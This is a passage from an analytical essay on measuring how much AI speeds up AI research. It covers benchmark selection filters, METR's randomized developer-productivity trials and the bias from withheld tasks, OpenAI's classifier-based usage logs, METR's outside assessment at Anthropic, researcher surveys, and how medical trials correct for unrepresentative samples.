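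In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could recognise good research before anyone had done it. Each model read two proposals for safety research and chose the better one. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The authors estimate that humans would agree with those labels 77% of the time.

The agents therefore beat experienced researchers at one kind of alignment work, but models did clearly worse than people at another. An evaluator who tested only measurable failures might conclude that AI can already replace alignment researchers. Testing only on TASTE might instead lead them to conclude that AI can't choose what those researchers should work on.

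Sarah Wang repeated TASTE with newer models in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and one scored below it. The newer models were better at most benchmarks, so general progress had not obviously improved this kind of judgement.

With only 92 pairs, though, small differences in score may be due to chance. A model that guessed at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. August's best score was at the edge of that range, and chance may have raised it because it was the highest of several. The fall from August to November could therefore be noise. The gap between 60% and the estimate for people is harder to attribute to chance, because it is more than three times the standard error of the model's score.

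The answer key is less certain than in the other study. If experts disagree about which proposal is better, a model could have good judgement and still not always match their labels. The labels are also opinions about research plans, and some highly rated plans will fail. A more direct test would be to carry out both proposals in a pair and see which produced more useful results, but this would be far more expensive.

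### Separating messiness from everything else

The tasks in these comparisons usually differ in several ways at once, so a gap in success rates may come from the filter or from differences in length, subject or grading.

| Comparison | Length | Subject | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench with and without setup files | Longer without | Same papers | Same |
| SWE-bench and its reviewed subset | Fewer long tasks in the subset | Same projects | Fewer faulty tests in the subset |
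| METR's cleaner and messier tasks | Adjusted for | May differ | A program for both |
| METR's coding tasks and evaluation design | Not matched | Different | A program for one, staff for the other |
| Measurable failures and TASTE | Not matched | Both safety research | Measured behaviour for one, expert labels for the other |

Comparing messy tasks with clean tasks of the same length can understate the effect of messiness, because messiness also makes a task longer. If a test builder deletes the definition of a near-duplicate from a task, a person has to spend time working one out. Suppose this turns a one-hour task into a three-hour task and also lowers the agent's log odds of success by 0.6. With the curve used earlier, the agent would complete the clean one-hour version 66% of the time and the messy three-hour version 29% of the time, a difference of 37 points. It would complete other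 clean three-hour tasks 43% of the time, so comparing the messy version with those would show a difference of only 14 points.

Both figures are correct. The 14-point difference compares messy and clean tasks of equal length, which is what METR's ratings measure. The 37-point difference applies when a benchmark replaces a messy task with its clean version. METR's adjustment for length may therefore understate how much a benchmark builder raises an agent's score by tidying up a task.

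The grading method can create a gap in success rates even when the tasks are identical. METR found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result, as in the maintainers' reviews of AI-written code, than when a program grades it. Grading may also explain some of the difference between coding and evaluation design. Having a person grade the coding tasks too would show how much of that difference remains.

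Differences in subject are harder to control for. Scoring philosophical arguments and deciding whether a training run is failing both require judgement, but a model may be good at only one of them. Nguyen and Fithian cite research on economically relevant tasks in which the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success. If that holds here, matching tasks on how long they take humans would remove less of the difference between subjects than it appears to.

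An evaluator could separate some of these effects by building several versions of the same task. The near-duplicate project could have four versions, with or without the definition and with clean or messy data. If a program and a person both graded every attempt, and the evaluator also timed people on each version, the results would show how much of the loss came from the missing definition, the messy data, the extra hours and the stricter grading. CORE-Bench's three levels already work this way for setup files, although its builders did not time people at each level. To turn these effects into an estimate for a whole company, the evaluator would also need to know how often the company's researchers have to supply their own definitions or clean their own data.

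## Experiments with developers on their own work

Most benchmarks test an agent working alone. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead examines how access to AI affects the time people take to finish their own work. It reports a randomized METR trial with 16 open-source software developers. Programming is only one part of AI R&D, although at least 40 of the trial's 246 tasks came from machine-learning projects. The trial avoids some of the filters that usually limit which tasks enter a benchmark, because its tasks needed no answer key and the developers wanted them done anyway.

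### A slowdown with early-2025 tools

The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed issues to work on, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each issue, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their own working time. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

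They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with this equation:

log T = α + β × A + δ × log F + error

T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The forecast is a good predictor of how long an issue will take, so including it makes the estimate of β more precise. It also corrects for the AI group having been assigned slightly harder issues by chance. A plain comparison of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown.

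After adjusting for developers' forecasts of how long each issue would take, issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown was measured with AI tools from February to June 2025, among developers who knew their code very well. It was larger on the kinds of issues they had often handled. Some found AI very helpful on unfamiliar work, and one thought it had saved him three hours on a task involving a tool he had never used.

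### Which tasks reached the coin flip

Becker and colleagues describe several task filters in their appendix, although they call the tasks "unfiltered" to distinguish them from artificial ones. The covariance formula applies to these filters too, with the time AI saves in place of the probability of success. A filter therefore makes AI look too useful if AI helps more on the tasks that remain than on the tasks removed.

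The developers chose the issues themselves and may have preferred ones they could describe clearly. AI tends to do better on clear tasks, but so do experts, and Becker and colleagues could not tell which effect was larger. Developers may also have left out work they did not want to do without AI, which would make AI look less useful. Nobody mentioned this during recruitment, but one developer said afterwards that he would probably not join another such study for that reason.

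METR also asked developers to split large issues into pieces of two hours or less where they could. One developer said his tasks were typical of his work but "sampled from the small end". Splitting a large feature means deciding how its parts fit together, so the developer had probably done some of the hardest thinking before the timed work began. Early-2025 tools worked better on small tasks than on large ones, so splitting probably made them look more useful than they were. Splitting could make a newer agent that can work alone for hours look less useful, because the developer has to instruct it and check its work for each piece.

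The trial left out design discussions and the time developers spend reviewing each other's code. If AI saved a developer 20 minutes on an issue but added 10 minutes to the review, the trial would therefore record twice the real saving. It did count the time developers spent revising their own code after a review, which averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

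Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made programmers more productive, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so the firms' output rose by less than the gain in coding. Leaving out review therefore probably makes AI look more useful than it is. Leaving out design discussions could have the opposite effect if AI makes them much shorter, but the trial has no data on that.

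Developers also chose to drop 24 issues they had listed, 11 of them because they proved too hard. Becker and colleagues checked these decisions and found no sign that the coin flip had influenced them. Even so, the results cover a somewhat easier set of tasks than the developers had planned.

### Passing the tests and being usable

The slowdown surprised METR partly because the best agents of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the 500 reviewed problems in SWE-bench Verified. Two later studies suggest that the way benchmarks grade code explains some of the discrepancy.

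METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two of the trial's projects. These issues had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). The researchers then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without changes.

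Four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. Two had other quality problems, such as code that was hard to maintain, and one did not do what the issue asked. The researchers, who had not written the code, roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the original developer had needed for the whole task.

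The researchers picked the 18 issues because the original developers had written tests for them, and started with the shortest. A lot of ordinary code has few tests or none. Issues that lend themselves to testing may be more clearly defined, as METR acknowledges, so the agent might have done worse than 38% on a random sample. The comparison of tests with human review therefore covers only work that a program can partly check. It is also small. Even if one attempt in six were usable, a sample of 15 would contain no usable ones about 6% of the time.

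In the larger study from March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which changes were human-written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their standards were either stricter than the original reviewers' or variable. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests includes this adjustment. Good solutions rarely failed the tests. METR found that this had happened on only one of the 27 issues it checked.

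The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code did not fix the problem, fixed it but broke other code, or worked but was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Newer models failed in less serious ways. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's failures were only in code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

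Acceptance was much higher in this study than in August, but the two studies differ too much for the increase to measure progress. METR told the maintainers in this study to ignore missing tests, which had been a fault in all four of the August attempts that passed. The problems were also far smaller, and the human solutions to them changed about 17 lines of code on average.

The models' automatic scores on the 95 issues were close to their scores on all 500, so METR's choice of projects probably introduced little bias. But OpenAI's reviewers had already removed many vague and long problems from the 500. Maintainers might have rejected even more of the agents' work on those problems.

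These studies help explain how an agent could pass many tests while its users lost time. In the 2025 trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. More than half said they often had to make major changes to what they accepted.

### The tasks developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and warned that they were unreliable.

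| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others declined to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse, but METR thinks the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI.

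A developer who withholds a task because they expect AI to save a lot of time on it removes the kind of task that would have raised the estimate. This is called selection on the expected effect. METR therefore thinks its figures probably understate the benefit of AI to these developers. The filters in research benchmarks more often make AI look better.

Withholding tasks in this way causes bias only if developers can tell where AI will help. The first trial suggests that they can, even though they were wrong about AI's average effect. AI did not slow them down on issues where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank.

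### How a real gain can shrink in the data

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, each of which takes two hours without AI. AI reduces the time needed by 10% on each of 60 routine tasks and by 60% on each of the other 40. All 100 tasks would take 200 hours without AI and 140 with it, so the true saving is 30%.

If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the remaining 70 would take 140 hours without AI and 116 with it, a saving of 17%. A trial with thousands of such developers would still converge on 17%, even though the coin flip works perfectly.

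A year later, a better tool cuts the time those 40 tasks take by 80%, and the developer refuses to do any of them unaided.

| | Tasks submitted | Measured saving | True saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool, all tasks submitted | 100 | 30% | 30% |
| First tool, 30 tasks withheld | 70 | 17% | 30% |
| Better tool, 40 tasks withheld | 60 | 10% | 38% |

The measured saving falls from 17% to 10% while the true saving rises from 30% to 38%, so a forecaster comparing the two trials would wrongly conclude that AI had become less useful.

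Nobody knows how large this bias was in METR's second trial, but a blogger called TFD (2026) made a rough estimate in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD estimated that AI cut developers' time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. Assuming that half the data was missing and resembled these more favourable cases, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%.

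TFD deliberately chose values that favoured a large saving, but the true saving could still exceed 20%, because the withheld tasks may be unlike anything in the data. Cutting a task from 20 hours to 2 saves 90% of the time. If tasks like that made up a tenth of developers' hours and AI saved 6% on the rest, the overall saving would be 14%. If they made up a third, it would be 34%. METR's survey counted the developers who withheld tasks, not the hours those tasks would have taken, so it can't be used to tell which share is closer to the truth. METR believes that only a minority of tasks were affected.

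### METR's new designs

In the February update, METR (2026) listed six ways to continue. One was to run shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that developers would accept losing AI for a while. Another was to assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or none. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who rely on AI would be even less likely to join. The others were to observe how people use AI, to use questionnaires, to give everyone the same task, and to keep testing agents on their own.

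METR has since tried two of these. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much the value of their work increased were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. A survey can include tasks that people would refuse to do without AI, but it relies on their judgement of how long those tasks would have taken without it. The developers in the first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong. METR's staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

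The other attempt was a pilot experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. Each participant had eight hours of working time to speed up the same fine-tuning program, which gives an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

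Every participant had an AI model and the same task, so participants could not withhold tasks and none had to work without AI. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it does not measure how much either one helps compared with no AI. METR, rather than the participants, also chose the task. It picked one that fits in a working day and has a result that a computer can time, which are two of the usual benchmark filters. Participants did not have to decide whether making that program faster was worth a day's work.

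### What the coin flip protects

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) distinguishes between internal validity, which is whether AI caused the difference between the groups in a study, and external validity, which is what other people, tasks and settings the result applies to. It recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, tasks and setting, not about AI in general.

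METR's trials randomly assigned tasks from developers' lists to be done with or without AI, so the two groups of tasks were equally hard on average, however the developers had chosen them. But random assignment can't correct for tasks that were left off the lists.

Even the first kind of protection works only if developers finish their tasks. In the first trial, they left nearly equal numbers of issues unfinished, seven without AI and six with it. In the second, some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks without AI. If they gave up on the slowest of these, the remaining tasks without AI would be too easy for a fair comparison, and AI would again look less useful than it was.

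The guidelines also set a strict standard for new causal claims, a p-value below 0.005. The slowdown in the first trial would not meet that standard, since its interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. The evidence against a large average speed-up on those tasks is much stronger, because the interval excludes any saving, let alone the 24% developers had forecast.

METR could learn more about the missing tasks by asking developers to log all their work, including tasks they refuse to submit, and to make the same two forecasts for each task. The log would show how many hours the withheld tasks account for and how much more developers expect AI to help with them than with the tasks they submit. The estimates so far lack both figures. The log would not show how much time AI actually saves on the withheld tasks.

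## What AI companies observe in their own research work

AI companies record the tasks their researchers give to agents, so they have part of the log that METR's developer trials lacked. These tasks come from real projects, and the agent has to work with whatever messy data and vague instructions the researcher provides. Nobody shortened the tasks to fit a test or chose them because a program could score them. But the record includes only the tasks that researchers decide to give to agents.

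A usage log has plenty of the work AI probably helps with most, but lacks the tasks people prefer to do themselves. This is roughly the reverse of the selection in METR's second developer trial, which was missing the first kind of work.

### How OpenAI judges its agents' work

In September, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. When the classifier could establish a task's outcome, it judged whether the agent had succeeded. For example, it could establish the outcome of a request to fix a crashing script if the session showed the script running afterwards. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and recorded whether the researcher had intervened.

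From January to July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. But over the last six months of the data, researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, with an updated method. It estimated how often agents succeeded without any intervention, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

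| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

The 79% average is hard to interpret without knowing how often there was a problem to find. If three-quarters of the monitored runs were healthy, an agent that always reported "no problem" could be right 75% of the time. The average is therefore weak evidence of how well agents make the rare decisions that matter most, such as whether to stop a three-week run on its ninth day.

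Classifier errors could also distort the trend. Suppose the classifier mislabels a tenth of successes and a tenth of failures. Measured rates of 23% and 46% would then correspond to true rates of about 16% and 45%, so the true improvement would be larger than the measured one. If the classifier instead relied too heavily on agents' own reports of success, both measured rates would be too high.

The human times are estimates too. If they depend partly on how the session went, an agent's long, failed attempt could inflate the time estimated for a task. That would move failures into the longer groups and exaggerate how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

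Whether to count tasks in which researchers intervened depends on the claim. Suppose an agent finishes 70 of 100 tasks, 40 of them with help. Its success rate is 70% if the helped tasks count and 30% if they don't. Those 40 tasks should count partly toward an estimate of hours saved, but not toward an estimate of how much research could continue without people. The unaided rate also depends on the researchers, who may step in when the agent would have recovered alone, or may not be watching when it needs help.

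### Which tasks researchers hand over

A researcher who delegates a task spends some time, c, on giving instructions and checking the result. If the agent fails, she still has to do the task herself, which takes time T. With a chance of success p, delegating saves time on average when

p × T > c, or p > c / T

For a three-hour task with 15 minutes of instructions and checking, delegating is worthwhile if the agent has more than an 8% chance of success. For a 30-minute task with the same overhead, the chance has to be above 50%. A researcher who follows this rule will delegate long tasks even when the agent will probably fail, but short tasks only when it will probably succeed. The success rate in the log would then fall with task length even if the agent were equally good at long and short tasks.

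Results that are hard to check raise c. If checking takes 90 minutes, the chance of success needed to justify delegating a three-hour task rises to 50%. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep some tasks for themselves, such as working out whether a surprising result is real. This resembles benchmark builders' preference for automatic scoring, although no rule requires researchers to choose tasks this way.

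If researchers can predict which tasks agents will succeed at and delegate those, the success rate on delegated tasks will be higher than it would be across all research tasks. The first developer trial suggests that people can predict this to some extent. But the bias could be small for long tasks whose results are easy to check, because the rule excludes few of them.

### How success can fall while agents improve

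Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks, 40% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones in January, and on 90%, 60% and 30% in October. If the company's work contains equal numbers of each, the agent's average success rate across all the work rises from 43% to 60%. The table shows four possible logs, each with 100 delegated tasks.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Success on delegated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
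| January | 80 | 20 | 0 | 72% |
| October, same choices | 80 | 20 | 0 | 84% |
| October, harder tasks | 50 | 40 | 10 | 72% |
| October, much harder tasks | 20 | 50 | 30 | 57% |

The same improvement in an agent can raise its success rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on which tasks researchers delegate. The success rate can also rise without any improvement in the agent. If the agent had stayed the same but researchers had learned to give it only easy tasks, its success rate would have risen from 72% to 80%.

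OpenAI acknowledges this problem. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both account for the increase since March. Grouping tasks by length partly addresses the problem, because a shift from one-hour tasks to six-hour tasks does not affect the rate for tasks of two to four hours. But tasks of the same length can still vary greatly in difficulty.

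The September report has evidence of changes that could push the success rate in either direction. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to hide improvement in the agents. They were also using agents much more to monitor runs, where success is high. At the November rates, the overall success rate would be 52% in a log with equal numbers of monitoring and serving-code tasks, and 68% in a log with four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, with no change in the agents.

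OpenAI could separate the two explanations by giving its October agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March. This would require restoring the code and data as they were in March, which may be impractical for some projects.

### Work without a clear outcome

The September results leave out tasks for which the classifier was uncertain about the outcome. If the November figures do the same, and a fifth of the delegated tasks of two to four hours were uncertain, the success rate on all such tasks would be between 37% (if every uncertain task failed) and 57% (if every one succeeded). If half were uncertain, the range would be 23% to 73%.

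These tasks are unlikely to be a random selection. By the end of a session about a broken script, it is usually clear whether the script works, while a session about why a method helps small models but not larger ones may end with a plausible explanation that nobody tests for weeks. Usage data can therefore leave out some of the same work that benchmark builders exclude because it has no answer key.

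OpenAI also left out points on its graph of success over time that had fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This is reasonable, since a success rate of 46% from 50 independent sessions has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. But applying the same rule to kinds of work would exclude any job that only a few dozen people do, however often they delegated it to AI. Deciding how to divide a company's computing power is probably such a job.

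The biggest gap is in planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's taxonomy and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce. Token share can understate the importance of planning, because a one-page plan may settle what a team does for a month, while monitoring a run can generate text for days. However, OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The agents' output therefore contains little evidence about how well they would do these tasks.

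### From delegated tasks to all research

The share of all research that agents complete depends on both their success rate on delegated tasks and how much of the work researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 46% of delegated work, measured in hours. They then complete about 5% of all the work if researchers delegate a tenth of it, and about 41% if researchers delegate nine-tenths.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the share of AI R&D performed by AI, which is closer to this total. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is close to a rating of 4 on the Epoch AI scale. The measure weights tasks by human working time, so a week of debugging counts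 more than a five-minute lookup. But it relies partly on ratings by Claude, which could be wrong about how much it contributed.

Other figures in the OpenAI reports measure activity. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour, and the November report gives an average of 5.7 per researcher. These figures count running time, so a day spent on a useless experiment adds as much as a day spent on a breakthrough. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but the company's computing power had grown too.

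Code output is similarly hard to interpret. In an analysis of Anthropic's figures, Thomas Kwa points out that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. For example, if coding took half of researchers' time and every result still needed the same amount of other work, instant coding would only double output. A larger rise could mean that agents also sped up the other work, or that researchers now write more code for each result.

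One of OpenAI's indicators is the number of requests researchers post in one of its main internal channels for technical help, which can be counted without judging individual sessions. That number has fallen, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that receives those requests instead. One team has also stopped holding troubleshooting office hours. This is good evidence that agents have taken over some support work, though it covers only one kind of task.

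### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outside evaluators can measure how fast a company's models improve instead of counting research tasks. If agents did most of the research but the remaining human work delayed everything, the models would improve more slowly.

METR's evaluators studied Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, and their combined effort came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

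The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
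| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who saw only released models would therefore have a filtered sample, since the company decides what to release and when.

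METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgement, because METR had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI.

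The filters on benchmark tasks still affect this result, because the index measures improvement on well-specified tasks. If training on tasks with checkable answers has increased the bias, models are improving at messy work more slowly than the index suggests. Saturation could instead make the index understate improvement, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life" that such contributions could come soon. So a company can speed up a great deal while people still do some of the most important work.

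Readers cannot check much of the evidence because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration. That may be true, but the redactions themselves only leave readers more uncertain and don't show whether to raise or lower the estimate.

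Access also depends on the company's cooperation. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It still disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), saying it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

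### Asking the researchers

Researchers can describe planning and judgement that usage logs hardly cover. In Epoch AI's 2024 interviews, researchers called forming hypotheses crucial to their work. OpenAI's 2026 interviews suggest that agents have started to help with this too. According to The Rundown AI, interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

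OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about what they would give up to keep frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. This suggests they find agents very useful, but the trade was hypothetical. Agents can also be indispensable for coding without being able to choose what to work on.

The METR survey published in May 2026 is larger and more detailed. Its 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. They were a convenience sample, drawn partly from METR's professional networks, and about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so the medians will be too high for the wider group if heavy users were more likely to reply.

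METR asked about both speed and value because people take on different work when AI makes it faster to do. Its example is a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without AI but is not very important. Suppose that in a 40-hour week she spends 35 hours on core tasks that would have taken 42 hours without AI, and five on dashboards that would have taken 50. She has done work that would have taken 92 hours without AI, so she is 2.3 times as fast. If the dashboards are worth only four hours of her core work without AI, her week is 1.15 times as valuable.

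METR asked about value in three ways. It asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. It also asked them for a fraction of the value. The answers were correlated but not equal, even where METR had expected two questions to give about the same result.

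On one of these measures, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first developer trial found a slowdown in the period that the recalled gain covers. The trial had different participants and measured time, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But the developers' estimates in that trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

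That trial is the only study METR knows of that has both surveyed and timed the same people. Nobody can simply subtract 40 points from current answers, because the tools and tasks have changed. METR looked closely at seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

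Surveys inside AI companies reach the right people but have often been small. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and one for Claude Mythos polled 130 people on the workplace messaging service Slack. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that such a survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its size, its coarse questions, its framing, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that an outside party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders instead. METR also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than researchers assessing their own work.

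### Comparing the three kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Useful for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Success on large numbers of real tasks, and changes in what people delegate | Work people keep for themselves, uncertain outcomes, the value of results |
| Outside assessments | The overall pace of improvement, and checks on a company's own account | Progress on messy tasks, evidence the company redacts |
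| Surveys and interviews | Planning, judgement, and reasons for not using AI | Accurate estimates of time and value, people who do not answer |

If Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's work and people do the other 74% at their old speed, the same staff could do at most 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. The METR estimate implies a larger speedup of about 1.7 times, from a pace of about 1.2 without AI to 2.0 with it. The difference may arise because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, because the 26% is too low, or because METR attributed too much to AI. Timing researchers on a random sample of the tasks they still lead, with and without AI, would help to test the first explanation.

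## How medical and policy trials correct for unrepresentative samples

Company logs, like benchmarks, cover some kinds of research work much better than others, and medical trials have a similar problem with patients. A randomized trial can accurately measure how well a treatment works for the people who enrolled, but those people are often younger, healthier or easier to follow than the people who will later receive it. *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* cites studies that found HIV trials would have excluded between 28% and 68% of the HIV-positive women in one cohort.

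The hospitals in a trial can be unrepresentative too. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, describes two large 1990s trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The operation worked relatively well in the trials, and its use then nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better with drugs.

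### Generalizing and transporting

In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, Degtiar and Rose (2021) say that researchers generalize a trial's result when its patients come from the target population, and transport it when at least some of them come from outside. In *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport*, Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022) give an example from breast cancer. If a trial enrolls only Stage 2 and 3 patients with large tumours, applying its result to all Stage 2 and 3 patients is generalizing. If it enrolls only Stage 3 patients, applying its result to Stage 2 patients is transporting.

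In both situations, as with filters on tasks, the trial's average is biased only if a patient's chance of enrolling is related to how much the treatment helps that patient.

### Averaging within groups

Suppose a trial enrolls 800 patients under 60 and 200 older ones, but half of all people with the disease are over 60. Without the drug, 20% of patients in each age group die within a year. With it, 10% of the younger patients and 18% of the older ones die. The drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in the younger group and 2 in the older. The average reduction across the trial is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points.

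Standardization replaces the trial's age mix with the target's:

effect in target = sum over groups of (effect in group × group's share of target)

This gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points.

The result depends on what researchers assume stays constant within a group. Suppose the younger patients in the target population are sicker than those in the trial, and 40% of them would die without the drug. If the drug always lowers the death rate by 10 points, 30% would die with it, but if it always halves the death rate, 20% would. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) points out that data can partly test such assumptions, but that extending them beyond the observed patients usually requires a theory of how the treatment works.

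### Weighting by the chance of selection

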